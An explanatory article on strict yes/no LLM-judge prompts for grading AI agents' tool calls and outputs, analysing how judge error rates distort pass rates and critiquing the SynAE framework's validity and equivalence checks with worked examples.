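# Strict yes/no judge prompts for checking tool calls and outputs

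## Tool calls, judges and the two kinds of wrong verdict

A strict yes/no judge prompt is an instruction for one language model to grade the work of another. The grading model, or judge, reads a task and what an AI agent did, then answers "yes" if the work is valid and "no" otherwise. It must answer "no" if the work is only partly right, and it must not explain its answer. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026), a framework for checking synthetic test data for agents, uses these rules in its prompts. The share of "yes" answers is then used as a summary figure, such as an agent's pass rate or the share of usable items in a dataset. The reliability of this figure depends on how often the judge accepts bad work, which raises the figure, and how often the judge rejects good work, which lowers it.

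### Tool calls

A language model on its own produces text. An agent is a language model connected to software that it can operate, for instance a weather service or a booking system, and the connection runs through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request by a model to run a named function with given arguments. In OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, a user asks about the weather in Paris, and the exchange between model and tool amounts to this:

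```
get_weather(location = "Paris")   →   {"temperature": "25", "unit": "C"}
```

The function name is `get_weather`, its one argument is `location`, and the value after the arrow is the result, 25 degrees Celsius. The developer's application, not the model, runs the function and sends the result back to the model, which then writes the final output, a sentence telling the user the temperature. A grader can check the call, the output or both. One can be right when the other is wrong, since a model may call the right function and then misreport the temperature.

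Many tasks need several calls, and later calls often use what earlier ones returned. Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2024), in *NESTFUL*, built a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) out of such sequences. In one task an artist wants to paint a circle on a square poster 3.4 feet on a side, so that the circle covers half of the poster, and the agent has to find the radius. Four calls do it:

```
var_0 = square_area(3.4)       →   11.56
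var_1 = divide(var_0, 2)       →   5.78
var_2 = divide(var_1, pi)      →   1.8398
var_3 = sqrt(var_2)            →   1.3564
```

The labels `var_0` to `var_3` only name stored results so that one call can use the result of another. A solution that names the first result `area`, or that divides by pi before dividing by 2, computes the same radius. A solution that omits the division by 2 also runs without an error message, but it returns the wrong radius, 1.9182 feet.

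### Ways to grade a call

Code can grade this sequence by comparing it with a reference, which is the expected calls or output written down beforehand (also called a gold answer or ground truth). *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, another benchmark, does this with syntax trees, which break a call into its parts before the comparison. Code can also run the calls and inspect the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which is graded on whether a reservation exists in the database, even if the agent says it has booked the flight. Both methods are programmatic checkers, fixed code that returns the same grade every time. Anthropic lists speed and low cost among the strengths of such code, and brittleness when a valid solution departs from the expected pattern among its weaknesses. A plain text comparison would fail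 the poster solution that says `area`. The solution would pass if it were run, but a developer who has only stored logs may have no working environment to run it in. A judge can read any log and tolerate any wording, but its verdicts may vary from run to run, it costs more than code, and someone has to compare it with human graders before relying on it.

### Validity checks and equivalence checks

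Prompts for judges pose one of two questions, and the open-source toolkit MLflow offers both behind a single yes/no verdict. In MLflow's *ToolCallCorrectness Judge*, a developer who supplies no expected calls gets a judgement of whether the agent's calls are reasonable, given the request and the available tools. This is a validity check: a judgement, made without a reference, of whether calls or outputs accomplish the task. If the developer does supply expected calls, the judge compares the actual calls with them by meaning. This is an equivalence check, a judgement of whether a candidate does the same as a reference. (A further setting switches the language model off and has code compare names and arguments directly.)

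Validity checks and equivalence checks go wrong in different ways. In a validity check, the judge has to work out what a correct solution would look like, and a model that could not solve the poster problem is unlikely to notice a missing division. An equivalence check doesn't require the judge to solve the problem, but the verdict depends on the reference. If the reference is faulty, even a judge that compares perfectly will reject good calls and accept bad ones. Some tasks, such as recommending a museum, also have many good answers. A valid answer may then differ in substance from the reference, so the judge can correctly answer "no" on equivalence even though the answer is valid.

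Even people can find it hard to decide whether a tool call is valid. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes a user who asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, and a model that fills in New York. The call is well formed and it runs, but one reader will think the model invented the argument and another will think it chose a sensible default. Anyone who wants to measure a judge has to decide such cases first, because every error rate below requires a correct answer for each item.

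### The table of verdicts

Once the true answers are fixed, each verdict is a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative. Here "valid" is the positive class, so "positive" means the judge answered yes.

| | Item is valid | Item is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Judge answers "yes" | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Judge answers "no" | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

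A false positive is an invalid call or output that the judge accepts, and a false negative is a valid one that it rejects. Safety evaluations often treat a violation as the positive class, which swaps the meanings of the two terms.

Two rates describe the judge. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid items that it accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of invalid items that it accepts:

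TPR = TP / (TP + FN)

FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

Statisticians also call the TPR sensitivity or recall, and they call 1 − FPR the true negative rate or specificity. Neither the TPR nor the FPR is informative alone. A judge that answers "yes" to everything has a perfect TPR of 1 but also an FPR of 1.

### From error rates to a pass rate

Let p be the true share of valid items in a set of N. The set then holds pN valid items, of which the judge accepts the fraction TPR, and (1 − p)N invalid items, of which it accepts the fraction FPR. Adding the accepted items and dividing by N gives

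judged pass rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) states the identity in this form, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent one from the law of total probability. The identity is exact when both rates are measured on the items in the set. With rates from another set, it holds only on average, and only if the judge errs as often on the new items as on the old ones. That condition can easily fail, because a call with one wrong digit is presumably harder to reject than a call to a nonexistent function, so a judge's FPR depends on the kind of invalid work it checks.

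Lee and colleagues use a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 as an illustration. Given 100 items, 60 of them valid, such a judge would accept 54 of the valid items and 12 of the 40 invalid ones. The judged pass rate would be 66%, six points above the true rate, because the judge wrongly accepts 12 items and wrongly rejects 6. In any set, the judged pass rate is too high when false positives outnumber false negatives, and too low when they are fewer.

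The direction of the error in the pass rate can therefore change while the judge stays the same. If 90 of the 100 items are valid, the judge accepts 81 valid items and 3 invalid ones and reports a pass rate of 84%, six points below the truth. If 75 are valid, it wrongly rejects 7.5 items and wrongly accepts 7.5 on average, so the pass rate comes out right even though 15 of every 100 verdicts are wrong.

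The judge also shrinks differences. The sets with 60 and 90 valid items differ by 30 points in true pass rate, but by only 18 in judged pass rate. Collot and colleagues point out that the judged gap is always the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, a quantity called Youden's J, which is 0.6 here. A developer who compares two agents with this judge will see three fifths of the real difference between them, if the judge has the same TPR and FPR for both agents' work. Solving the identity for p gives an estimate of the true pass rate from the judged one, provided that someone has measured TPR and FPR.

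### F1 and Cohen's kappa

Papers that test a judge against people often condense the four cells into a single number. One common choice is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the TPR and precision, where precision is the share of accepted items that really are valid. In terms of the cells,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Cohen's kappa instead measures agreement between two raters and subtracts the agreement to expect by chance:

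κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which judge and human agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each answered at random while keeping their own overall rate of "yes" answers. In the example with 60 valid items, judge and human agree on 54 + 28 = 82 items, so pₒ is 0.82. The judge answers yes on 66% of the items and the human on 60%, so pₑ = 0.66 × 0.60 + 0.34 × 0.40 = 0.532, and kappa is 0.288 / 0.468, or about 0.62. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. A widely used scale labels values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but its cut-offs are a convention not based on evidence.

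Swapping the counts of false positives and false negatives changes neither number. The lenient judge below is the one from the example, and the severe judge has the lenient judge's two error counts swapped.

| | Lenient judge | Severe judge |
|---|---|---|
| TP | 54 | 54 |
| FP | 12 | 6 |
| FN | 6 | 12 |
| TN | 28 | 28 |
| True share of valid items | 60% | 66% |
| Judged pass rate | 66% | 60% |
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.82 |
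| FPR | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Kappa | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The severe judge understates the pass rate by as much as the lenient judge overstates it, and a reader cannot distinguish the two from F1 or kappa. The F1 formula adds false positives and false negatives together. Kappa treats the judge and the human as interchangeable raters, so it stays the same when the two error counts are swapped, which is equivalent to swapping the raters.

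F1 also ignores true negatives, which Collot and colleagues regard as a fatal flaw in a metric for choosing a judge. On a set with 90 valid items in 100, a judge that always answers "yes" scores an F1 of 0.95 without catching a single invalid item, while its kappa is zero. But kappa also depends on the mix of items, and when one class is rare it can fall towards zero even for a judge that handles the rare class well. To work out how a judge affects a pass rate, a reader needs the TPR and the FPR, or the four counts needed to compute them.

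### Why ask for one word, and what it may cost

A one-word verdict appeals mostly for practical reasons. It is cheap, because providers charge for the text a model writes, and a line of code can read it without searching a paragraph for the conclusion. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* suggests asking for only "correct" or "incorrect" because purely qualitative assessments are hard to process quickly and at scale.

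A yes/no answer also removes middle scores. According to hamel.dev's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025), the difference between a 3 and a 4 varies from one annotator to the next, and annotators tend to choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions. This argument is about people who label data, and it applies to a language model only if the model uses scales in a similar way. But whether people or a model give the scores, an average of 3.4 is hard to interpret for a developer who has to decide whether to release an agent.

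Banning explanations can make a judge less accurate and its grades harder to review. The Anthropic guide that recommends a fixed verdict also recommends letting the judge reason first and then discarding the reasoning, on the grounds that this improves grading, especially when the judgement is complex. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece can build on those before it. A judge that first writes down 11.56 and 5.78 can use those figures in the last step of the poster problem. A judge that outputs only a verdict has to reach that step without them, unless the model reasons in hidden text before it answers. Explanations also help anyone who reviews the grades. MLflow pairs its yes or no with a rationale that identifies the problematic call, whereas a reviewer given only a "no" has to grade the item again from scratch.

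A judge that can only answer "yes" or "no" must choose one even when it lacks the information to decide, so its bias determines the verdict in doubtful cases. A bias towards "yes" raises the FPR, and a bias towards "no" lowers the TPR. The pass rate doesn't show that any cases were doubtful. Anthropic advises giving the judge the option to return "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

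Counting partial correctness as "no" makes the boundary between the two verdicts clear. An agent is partially correct when it meets some but not all requirements of a task, for example when a user asks for the weather in Paris and in London and the agent looks up only Paris. Under this rule, the pass rate is easy to interpret as the share of tasks done completely, but it doesn't distinguish partial success from complete failure. Anthropic argues for partial credit, giving the example of a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund, which is still better than an agent that fails immediately. Separate yes/no checks for each requirement, which hamel.dev proposes in place of a scale, would preserve this distinction but require more checks.

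The rule may also change how the judge errs. It should lower the FPR, since it tells the judge to reject half-finished work that a lenient grader would accept. But a judge told to look for gaps may find them where there are none, such as in a call that omits an optional argument, which would also lower the TPR. Adding an instruction to accept differences that don't change the result makes the judge more lenient, but risks accepting a call whose difference does matter.

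## SynAE: judging synthetic tool calls without a reference

Developers often test an agent on a fixed set of recorded tasks. Each record holds the user's requests, the reference tool calls and often a final output. A company may have too few real records, or be unable to use them because they contain private emails or travel details, so many developers have a language model write synthetic ones. Wang and colleagues built SynAE to measure how well a synthetic dataset can stand in for a real one or fill its gaps.

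SynAE measures the fidelity, diversity and validity of synthetic data. Fidelity is how closely the synthetic data resembles the real data, for instance in how often each tool appears. Diversity is how much the synthetic samples differ from one another. Validity is whether a sample's calls or output accomplish its own task, and SynAE's validity rate is the share of a dataset's samples that the judge passes. Validity was probably added late, since the abstract of *ESDAE*, apparently an earlier version of the framework, gives results only for fidelity and diversity.

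A dataset can do well on fidelity and diversity and still be useless as a test if its reference calls are faulty, for instance if they search for museums when the user asked for stadiums. There is usually no second answer key to catch such a mistake, because the synthetic record is the answer key. SynAE therefore makes a validity check, and by default a language model does the judging. Users who have a programmatic checker can substitute it. (A separate SynAE prompt, for scoring agents, does compare calls with a reference.)

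### The validity prompt

The system prompt, which sets the judge's role, tells it to answer with "ONLY 'yes' or 'no'" and adds "Never provide explanations or reasoning." The rest of the prompt names the job, which is to check a sequence of tool calls for an assistant that recommends attractions, and then gives the conversation and the calls. Two evaluation rules follow:

- "Tool call must accomplish the goal of the conversation"
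- "Partial correctness = NO"

The prompt ends with the question of whether the tool call correctly implements the conversation, followed by the line "Answer (yes/no):". The prompt for final outputs is the same, with "output" in place of "tool call".

The first rule is about the result, so a sequence of calls should pass whatever route it takes to the goal. But the prompt mentions only one goal, while a conversation may contain several requests, and the user may drop one partway through. The judge has to infer which requests still stand at the end, and the second rule requires the sequence to fulfill all of them. Neither rule covers redundant calls or sensible defaults that the user never asked for, so the judge has to apply its own standard there, and its yes/no answer doesn't show what that standard was.

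### What the judge sees

The prompt for tool calls has slots only for the conversation and the calls. It omits the results of the calls and the tool definitions, which describe the functions a model can call and the arguments they take.

This matters for hallucinated tool names and arguments, which Wang and colleagues give as a typical cause of invalid samples. One of their test datasets comes from *T1* (Chakraborty, Dashore and colleagues, 2025), which contains simulated conversations about travel and matching plans written as code that calls tools. The attraction part of T1 has six tools, including `search_attractions` and `sort_results`. A judge that has never seen the list can reject a tool name only if it looks implausible, so it has no reason to reject a call to `find_attractions`, which doesn't exist.

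In the SynAE demo's documentation, Wang and colleagues ask users for a list of the agent's tools and explain that SynAE uses it to evaluate whether tool calls are valid. But the published prompt has no place for such a list, so the demo may use a longer prompt or check the tool names separately.

The judge of final outputs has even less information, because it reads the conversation and the recommendation but not the calls or their results. If the agent recommends a museum that no search returned, the text looks just like a correct recommendation. So the output check can establish that an answer fits the question, but not that it is true. A stronger check was possible in principle for T1, which comes with working tools, because code could run the calls and inspect the results.

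### The judge model and its cost

The judge in the experiments was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. It gave one verdict per item. The T1 dataset has 225 samples, each with tool calls and an output to judge, so a validity check takes 450 model calls. The 200 samples from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard have only tool calls to judge, so they take 200 model calls. The ACP dataset has 260 planning questions with only outputs to judge, so it takes 260.

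Wang and colleagues estimate that replacing the open models with GPT-5.4-mini would cost less than $5 per dataset. This includes scoring the agents, which on T1 takes another 1,350 calls per agent. So cost is a weak reason to use the small judge, at least on datasets of this size.

### The Invalidation experiment

To test whether the validity rate responds to bad data, Wang and colleagues ran an experiment called Invalidation, in which they kept a dataset's instructions but gave a fraction v of the samples wrong contents. They replaced tool-call inputs with ones that don't satisfy the instruction, and did the same for outputs. On T1, the validity rates for calls and outputs both fell steadily as v rose, with a slope of about −1. They conclude that SynAE "effectively captures validity variations".

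The identity for the judged pass rate shows what such a slope implies. Suppose that every sample is valid before the damage. Afterwards the true share of valid samples is p = 1 − v, and so

validity rate = TPR × (1 − v) + FPR × v = TPR − (TPR − FPR) × v

The line starts at the TPR when no samples are damaged and ends at the FPR when all are, so its slope is FPR − TPR. Since both rates lie between 0 and 1, a slope of −1 requires a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, meaning the judge makes no errors. At a slope of −0.95, the judge wrongly rejects at most 5% of the valid samples and wrongly accepts at most 5% of the damaged ones.

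Taken at face value, these results show that a small model judged T1 almost perfectly without being allowed to explain its answers. But the results at both ends of the line are easier to achieve than they look.

The upper end depends on how the starting data were produced. T1 has no final outputs, so Wang and colleagues had a language model write them and a judge then filter the samples, according to the description of their code. The Invalidation experiment starts from the samples that passed, and a judge will approve samples it has already approved, whatever its TPR.

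Filtering samples with the same judge that later grades them can hide the judge's errors. Suppose 240 of 300 samples are valid, and the judge has a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.30. It passes 180 valid samples and 18 invalid ones. If it then grades these 198 samples again and repeats its verdicts, the validity rate is 1.0, even though 9% of the samples are invalid and the judge would still reject a quarter of valid samples in an unfiltered set. The description of the code doesn't name the model that did the filtering. If it was a different model from the judge, the starting validity rate would not be guaranteed to be exactly 1, but the filter would still have removed many of the samples that a judge is likely to reject.

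The lower end of the line is better evidence, since no filter had approved the damaged samples. The judge accepted very few of them. But these samples were crudely wrong, because Wang and colleagues replaced whole inputs or outputs with ones that don't fit, rather than changing a single detail in correct ones. If someone asks for art and scenic attractions in two cities and the answer covers only one city, a judge has to read closely to notice. An answer written for another conversation is much easier to reject, and the rule about partial correctness is irrelevant to it because nothing in it is right.

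Invalidation can be run on the other two datasets as well, but the paper plots the curve for T1 only.

### Agreement with people

Wang and colleagues also compared the judge, Mistral-7B-Instruct, with human labels on 100 randomly chosen synthetic T1 samples. The labels recorded whether the calls and outputs fulfilled the tasks. The F1 score was 0.86 and Cohen's kappa was 0.61. They call this substantial agreement and consider the judge a reliable default where no programmatic checker exists.

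SynAE doesn't report how many of the judge's errors were false positives and how many were false negatives. We can look for tables of whole numbers that add up to 100 and give the published F1 and kappa after rounding. Every such table has exactly 18 disagreements between judge and human, but the split between false positives and false negatives can vary, as these three tables show.

| | Even split | Lenient judge | Severe judge |
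|---|---|---|---|
| TP | 55 | 57 | 57 |
| FP | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| FN | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| TN | 27 | 25 | 25 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| TPR | 86% | 100% | 76% |
| FPR | 25% | 42% | 0% |
| True share of valid samples | 64% | 57% | 75% |
| Judged validity rate | 64% | 75% | 57% |

The judge may have accepted none of the invalid samples, a quarter of them, or 42%. Its validity rate may have been exactly right or off by 18 points in either direction.

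The calculation assumes one label per sample. Since people looked at both calls and outputs, there may have been two labels per sample, or 200 in all. The ambiguity would remain, because doubling every count in the table leaves F1 and kappa unchanged. A single score would then also mix the judge's errors on calls with its errors on outputs.

The sample is also small. If half the samples are invalid, the FPR is based on 36 of them, and chance alone could move it by about 14 points either way.

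Even so, the human check is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect judge. In the three tables, the difference between TPR and FPR is 0.61, 0.58 and 0.76. If these rates had held in the Invalidation experiment, the line would have fallen with a slope between about −0.6 and −0.8, not −1. The most likely reason for the gap is that the human check used synthetic samples with whatever mistakes the generator had made, whereas Invalidation used samples that a judge had approved and then damaged them in ways that were easy to see. The human check is therefore the better guide for a developer who wants to check freshly generated data.

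### Planning questions

The ACP dataset requires the most work from the judge, because the only way to check an answer is to solve the problem. The dataset comes from *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024), which derives questions about planning from formal descriptions of 13 small worlds, so the correct answers can be proved.

SynAE uses two types of question from this benchmark, with ten of each type per world. An applicability question asks whether an action is possible in a given state. One example asks whether a ferry at location l0 can travel from l1 to l0. It can't, because it isn't at l1. A progression question asks whether some fact holds after an action, such as whether the ferry is empty once a car has boarded. The answer to either type is a single word, yes or no. If the agent answers "no" to the question about the ferry's travel, the judge has to answer "yes" to mark it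 correct, and this reversal alone might cause a small model to make mistakes.

Wang and colleagues tried several ways of making synthetic ACP data. In Blank Filling, they hid each word of a question with probability p and had a language model fill the gaps. When p is 0, no words are hidden, so the questions should be the originals, but the validity rate was only 0.627.

What this number means depends on where the answers came from. If they were the benchmark's provably correct answers, every sample was valid, so the validity rate would equal the TPR and the judge would have rejected 37% of the correct answers. The prompt that Wang and colleagues used to fill the gaps suggests this, since it includes the intended answer along with the masked question. But they write in their general description of the method that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small open model, generated the outputs for synthetic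 questions. In that case, many answers would have been wrong, and even a perfect judge would have reported a rate well below 1.

The accuracy figures from Kokel and colleagues fit either account. Llama-3.1 8B answered 65% of the applicability questions and 64% of the progression questions correctly, so a perfect judge would score its answers at about 0.65. An instruction-tuned 7B Mistral model, like the judge, got 63% and 62%. If such a judge accepted a correct answer only when it would have given the same one, the score would be about 0.62. The observed 0.627 is within about two points of both predictions. Both predictions are approximate because Kokel and colleagues gave the models two worked examples and let them reason before answering.

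In a second method, Oversampling, Wang and colleagues filled a share r of the dataset with copies of one sample and drew the rest from the other samples. With r at 0, the set should again consist of ordinary original questions, but the validity rate was 0.827 rather than 0.627. The gap is 52 of 260 samples, far more than chance would produce. Something other than the questions must have differed between the two runs, perhaps the source of the answers. Wang and colleagues do not explain the gap.

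As r rises, the validity rate falls, reaching 0.242 when one question fills the whole set. The fall seems to come from the judge rejecting most copies of that particular question, rather than from duplication itself. If the judge accepts 82.7% of the ordinary samples and 24.2% of the copies, a set with equal parts of both should score about 0.53, close to the reported 0.565. The same calculation comes within four points of every other reported value. If Wang and colleagues had copied an easier question, the rate might have risen.

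The figure of 0.242 is also odd because the rate would have been 0 or 1 if the question, the answer and the verdict had been the same every time. Either the agent gave different answers to the same question, the judge gave different verdicts on the same answer, or both happened.

Each ACP answer is a single word with a known correct value, so code can grade it without a judge, as Wang and colleagues do when they score agents on ACP. Grading the samples in the validity check the same way, at least where the questions are the originals, would separate the agent's errors from the judge's.

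Kokel and colleagues' results are also relevant to the ban on reasoning. GPT-4o answered 97% of the applicability questions correctly when it had two worked examples and could reason step by step, but only 68% when it had no examples and had to answer directly. On progression questions, its accuracy fell from 95% to 72%. A judge limited to one word also has to answer directly and without examples, so these figures suggest that even a much stronger model than Mistral-7B would have misjudged many ACP answers.

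It is uncertain how much of the loss comes from missing reasoning and how much from missing examples. Kokel and colleagues found that two other models did best on multiple-choice questions with examples and no reasoning. Results also varied a lot between models. Llama-3.1 405B, a very large open model, lost only 7 points on applicability and 2 on progression. o1-preview, which reasons in hidden text before it answers, reached 88% and 95% without examples.

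### A case study of repairing a dataset

Wang and colleagues present a case study in which a developer uses SynAE to repair a lopsided dataset. To create the dataset, they discarded 90% of T1's samples about culture, sport, food and guided tours. SynAE gave this skewed set a validity score of 1.0 and a diversity score of 0.48, compared with 0.72 for the full data. The perfect validity score is expected, since the case study starts from the same filtered samples as the Invalidation experiment.

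The developer first tries a simple remedy, replacing words in existing instructions. For example, a request for "art" attractions in Canada becomes one for "sporting" attractions. Diversity rises to 0.65, but validity drops to 0.82 because the rest of the sample was written for the old request. The assistant still asks whether the user prefers museums or concerts, and the tool calls and output no longer match the instruction.

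This is a more realistic test of the judge than Invalidation, because the error came from a shortcut that a developer might take. The judge clearly detected much of the damage, but Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the relabelled samples were invalid, so we don't know whether it detected all of it. The relabelling raised the four rare types from 16% to 39% of all attraction types in the set, a large enough change to make a loss of 18 points at least plausible.

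The developer then tries NeMo, NVIDIA's tool for generating synthetic data, which writes whole conversations that fit the new topic. Validity returns to 0.98 when NeMo uses a Llama model, and to 0.99 with either a Nemotron model or GPT-4o-mini. Only GPT-4o-mini also keeps the data close to the original, with a fidelity of 0.94, so the developer chooses it.

The ranking of relabelling below NeMo is believable, because the judge's errors would have to differ greatly between the two methods to produce a 16-point gap. The high scores are harder to interpret. A judged rate is a weighted average of the TPR and the FPR, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. A judge with a TPR of 86%, as in the table with an even split of errors, couldn't give new data a score of 0.98, however good the data, but a judge that never rejects valid work could. However, the augmented sets presumably still contain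 the original samples, which had passed the filter and so raise the average.

Other runs in the paper support this reading. Wang and colleagues used NeMo to generate entire T1 datasets with models from Mistral, NVIDIA and Meta, and the validity rate for outputs ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. These figures are evidence against the severe judge in the table above, whose TPR of 76% would cap the rate near the bottom of that range. The errors could still be evenly split, or the judge could be lenient.

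### Separate questions instead of one verdict

Before SynAE, Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024) had already used a model to check synthetic tool data in *Quality Matters*. They examined ToolBench and ToolAlpaca, two datasets that ChatGPT helped to write and that developers use to train agents, and divided validity into six yes/no criteria. Three concern whether the instruction contains the necessary details, whether its requests belong together, and whether the available tools can solve it. The other three concern whether the argument values in the calls match the instruction, whether the calls cover every request, and whether any call is superfluous. Wang and colleagues write that earlier work evaluated only the instructions and avoided systematically evaluating the calls, which is too strong because these last three criteria apply to the calls.

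The judge was an early version of ChatGPT, and it worked under easier conditions than the judge in SynAE. When deciding whether the calls were sufficient, it was given the tools' documentation and worked examples that put an explanation before the verdict.

For three of the criteria, asking the model directly still worked poorly. When Iskander and colleagues asked whether an instruction was specific enough, the model agreed with human labels on 54% of 50 ToolBench samples, barely better than a coin toss, and caught 36% of the faulty instructions. They then had the model extract the value of each required argument from the instruction and mark the ones it couldn't find, and code counted the instruction as faulty if any were missing. Agreement rose to 74%, and the share of faulty instructions caught to 84%. The model was evidently better at finding missing values than at judging whether an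 instruction was complete.

Iskander and colleagues treat an error as the positive class, so their "recall" is the share of faulty samples caught, or 1 − FPR in the terms used here. With all six criteria combined, they report a recall of 0.95, a precision of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.92 on the ToolBench samples. These scores make the judge look better than it was because very few of the samples were valid. The published figures imply that people found between 41 and 44 of the 50 samples faulty, and that the judge missed 2 of these and rejected 5 of the 6 to 9 valid samples. Its FPR was about 5%, but its TPR was at most 44%. On ToolAlpaca the same calculation gives an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 57%.

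This judge was harsh, as expected when a sample must pass six tests and each can wrongly reject it. It flagged errors in 84.0% of the training samples in ToolBench and 44.8% of those in ToolAlpaca. The ToolBench figure is close to what people found in the small sample, mainly because there were so few valid items for the judge to reject.

A severe judge can still make a good filter. Iskander and colleagues trained one model on 10,000 ToolBench samples that had met all six criteria, and it passed 52% of the test tasks. A model trained on 10,000 random samples passed 35%, and one trained on 73,000 unfiltered samples passed 45%. ChatGPT also graded these tests, but the gap between the two equal-sized sets is well outside the reported margins of error. With 125,000 samples to choose from, a filter can reject half of the good ones with little harm, as long as it lets few bad ones through. But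 when the judge is used to measure a validity rate, every good sample it rejects lowers the result.

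## Accepting different variable names and a different order of calls

A synthetic dataset can pass the validity check and still represent real data poorly, because its tasks may be much easier or harder. Wang and colleagues therefore run the same agents on both datasets and compare their success rates. An agent succeeds at a task when its calls do the same thing as the reference calls, and SynAE checks this equivalence with a second prompt.

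### The comparison prompt

The system prompt is the same as before, so the judge may answer only "yes" or "no". The rest of the prompt contains the conversation, the expected tool calls and the actual ones. For T1, it gives four rules:

- The actual calls must accomplish the same goal as the expected calls.
- Semantic equivalence is acceptable, for instance "OR" for "Oregon", or reordered operations with the same result.
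- Partial correctness means "no".
- Different names for variables or caches are acceptable "if functionality identical".

The version for the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) has the same rules but doesn't mention caches or Oregon. A third version, for final outputs, accepts different wording if the content is equivalent.

The closing question is whether the actual calls correctly implement the conversation "based on expected". This mixes a check against the conversation with a check against the reference. If the reference is wrong and the agent is right, the judge can answer "yes" because the calls fit the conversation or "no" because they differ from the reference, and its one-word verdict doesn't show which check it applied.

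In the Oregon example, a person reads "OR" and "Oregon" as the same place, but a tool that compares the argument with a stored string may find nothing under one of the spellings. The judge doesn't see the tool's code, so it can't check whether both spellings work. The instructions for agents in *T1* avoid the problem by requiring values exactly as they appear in the conversation, so an agent may not turn "new york" into "New York" or "NYC". SynAE's judge may therefore accept a call that breaks T1's rules and fails when run.

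### Why cached results have names

Users in T1 often narrow an earlier request, for example by asking for flights from New York to Boston and then for only those under $500. To avoid a second search, the agent caches the first results under a name, or key, and fetches them later. In T1's example, the follow-up takes two calls. The first fetches the results saved under the key `flights_nyc_bos`, and the second passes them to the tool `filter_flights` with a budget of 500.

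The agent makes up the key. It must be unique, but another agent could just as well save the same flights under `boston_trip`. Before writing the next plan, the agent reads a summary of the cache and picks the key it needs. The names of the result variables are equally arbitrary.

T1's scoring mostly ignores arbitrary names. It counts how often each tool appears and compares the arguments of matching calls, except for arguments that hold an earlier result and all arguments of calls that save or fetch cached results. It also treats lists as sets, so their order doesn't matter. T1 checks whether the agent served the complete request by running the code and comparing a summary of the resulting cache with the one from the reference.

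### When two sequences are equivalent

A graph makes equivalence precise. Each call is a node, labeled with the tool's name and any fixed arguments, such as `city="Portland"`. When one call uses the result of another, an arrow runs from the call that produced the result to the call that uses it, labeled with the argument it fills. If the result passes through a cache, the arrow starts from the source of whatever the agent last saved under that key, and the graph omits the saving and fetching. The graph therefore contains no variable names or cache names.

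Two sequences are equivalent under renaming and reordering if their graphs match. Formally, there must be a one-to-one pairing φ between the calls of the two sequences such that

label(φ(u)) = label(u) for every call u, and

u → v with label k in the first graph exactly when φ(u) → φ(v) with label k in the second.

This allows any consistent renaming. It also allows any order in which each call comes after the calls whose results it uses.

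When tools only look up or compute things, matching graphs guarantee the same results, but different graphs can also give the same result. In the poster problem from NESTFUL, dividing by pi before dividing by 2 changes the graph but not the radius. The graph test would reject that solution, which is a false negative, whereas SynAE's prompt accepts reordered operations that give the same result.

The test can wrongly accept a different order when calls change something. Suppose one call moves a meeting to 3 pm and another moves it to 4 pm. Neither uses the other's result, so no arrow connects them and the test allows either order, but the meeting ends up at whichever time was set last. The grader can fix this by adding an arrow between two calls whenever one changes state that the other reads or changes. This requires knowing what each tool changes, which a log of calls may not show.

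Cache names can also matter beyond the turn in which the agent chose them. If a grader compares one turn at a time, an agent that saves flights as `boston_trip` matches a reference that saves them as `flights_nyc_bos`. This is harmless if the same agent writes the next turn and uses its own key. But if the next turn comes from the recorded conversation, its calls will use `flights_nyc_bos`, which isn't in the cache. A consistent renaming has to cover every turn that uses the name.

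### A worked example

Suppose a user asks what there is to see in Portland and San Antonio. In the next turn, the user wants only the art attractions in Portland and the scenic ones in San Antonio. With T1's tools, the reference could be as follows, with the second turn starting on the fifth line:

```
p = search_attractions(city="Portland")
save_to_cache("portland", p)
s = search_attractions(city="San Antonio")
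save_to_cache("san_antonio", s)
a = get_results_from_cache(key="portland")
art = filter_attractions(prior_results=a, type="art")
b = get_results_from_cache(key="san_antonio")
scenic = filter_attractions(prior_results=b, type="scenic")
```

An equivalent solution starts with San Antonio and uses other names throughout:

```
x1 = search_attractions(city="San Antonio")
save_to_cache("texas_trip", x1)
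x2 = search_attractions(city="Portland")
save_to_cache("oregon_trip", x2)
x3 = get_results_from_cache(key="texas_trip")
x4 = filter_attractions(prior_results=x3, type="scenic")
x5 = get_results_from_cache(key="oregon_trip")
x6 = filter_attractions(prior_results=x5, type="art")
```

A faulty near copy repeats the reference word for word except in the seventh line, where it fetches the wrong cache:

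```
b = get_results_from_cache(key="portland")
```

The near copy runs without an error message, but it returns scenic attractions in Portland and nothing for San Antonio. In the graphs of the reference and the equivalent solution, the Portland search feeds the art filter and the San Antonio search feeds the scenic filter. In the near copy's graph, the Portland search feeds both filters and the San Antonio search feeds neither.

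| Grading method | Equivalent solution | Near copy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text match | reject | reject |
| T1's scores for tool counts and arguments | full marks | full marks |
| Graph test | accept | reject |
| SynAE's rules, correctly applied | yes | no |

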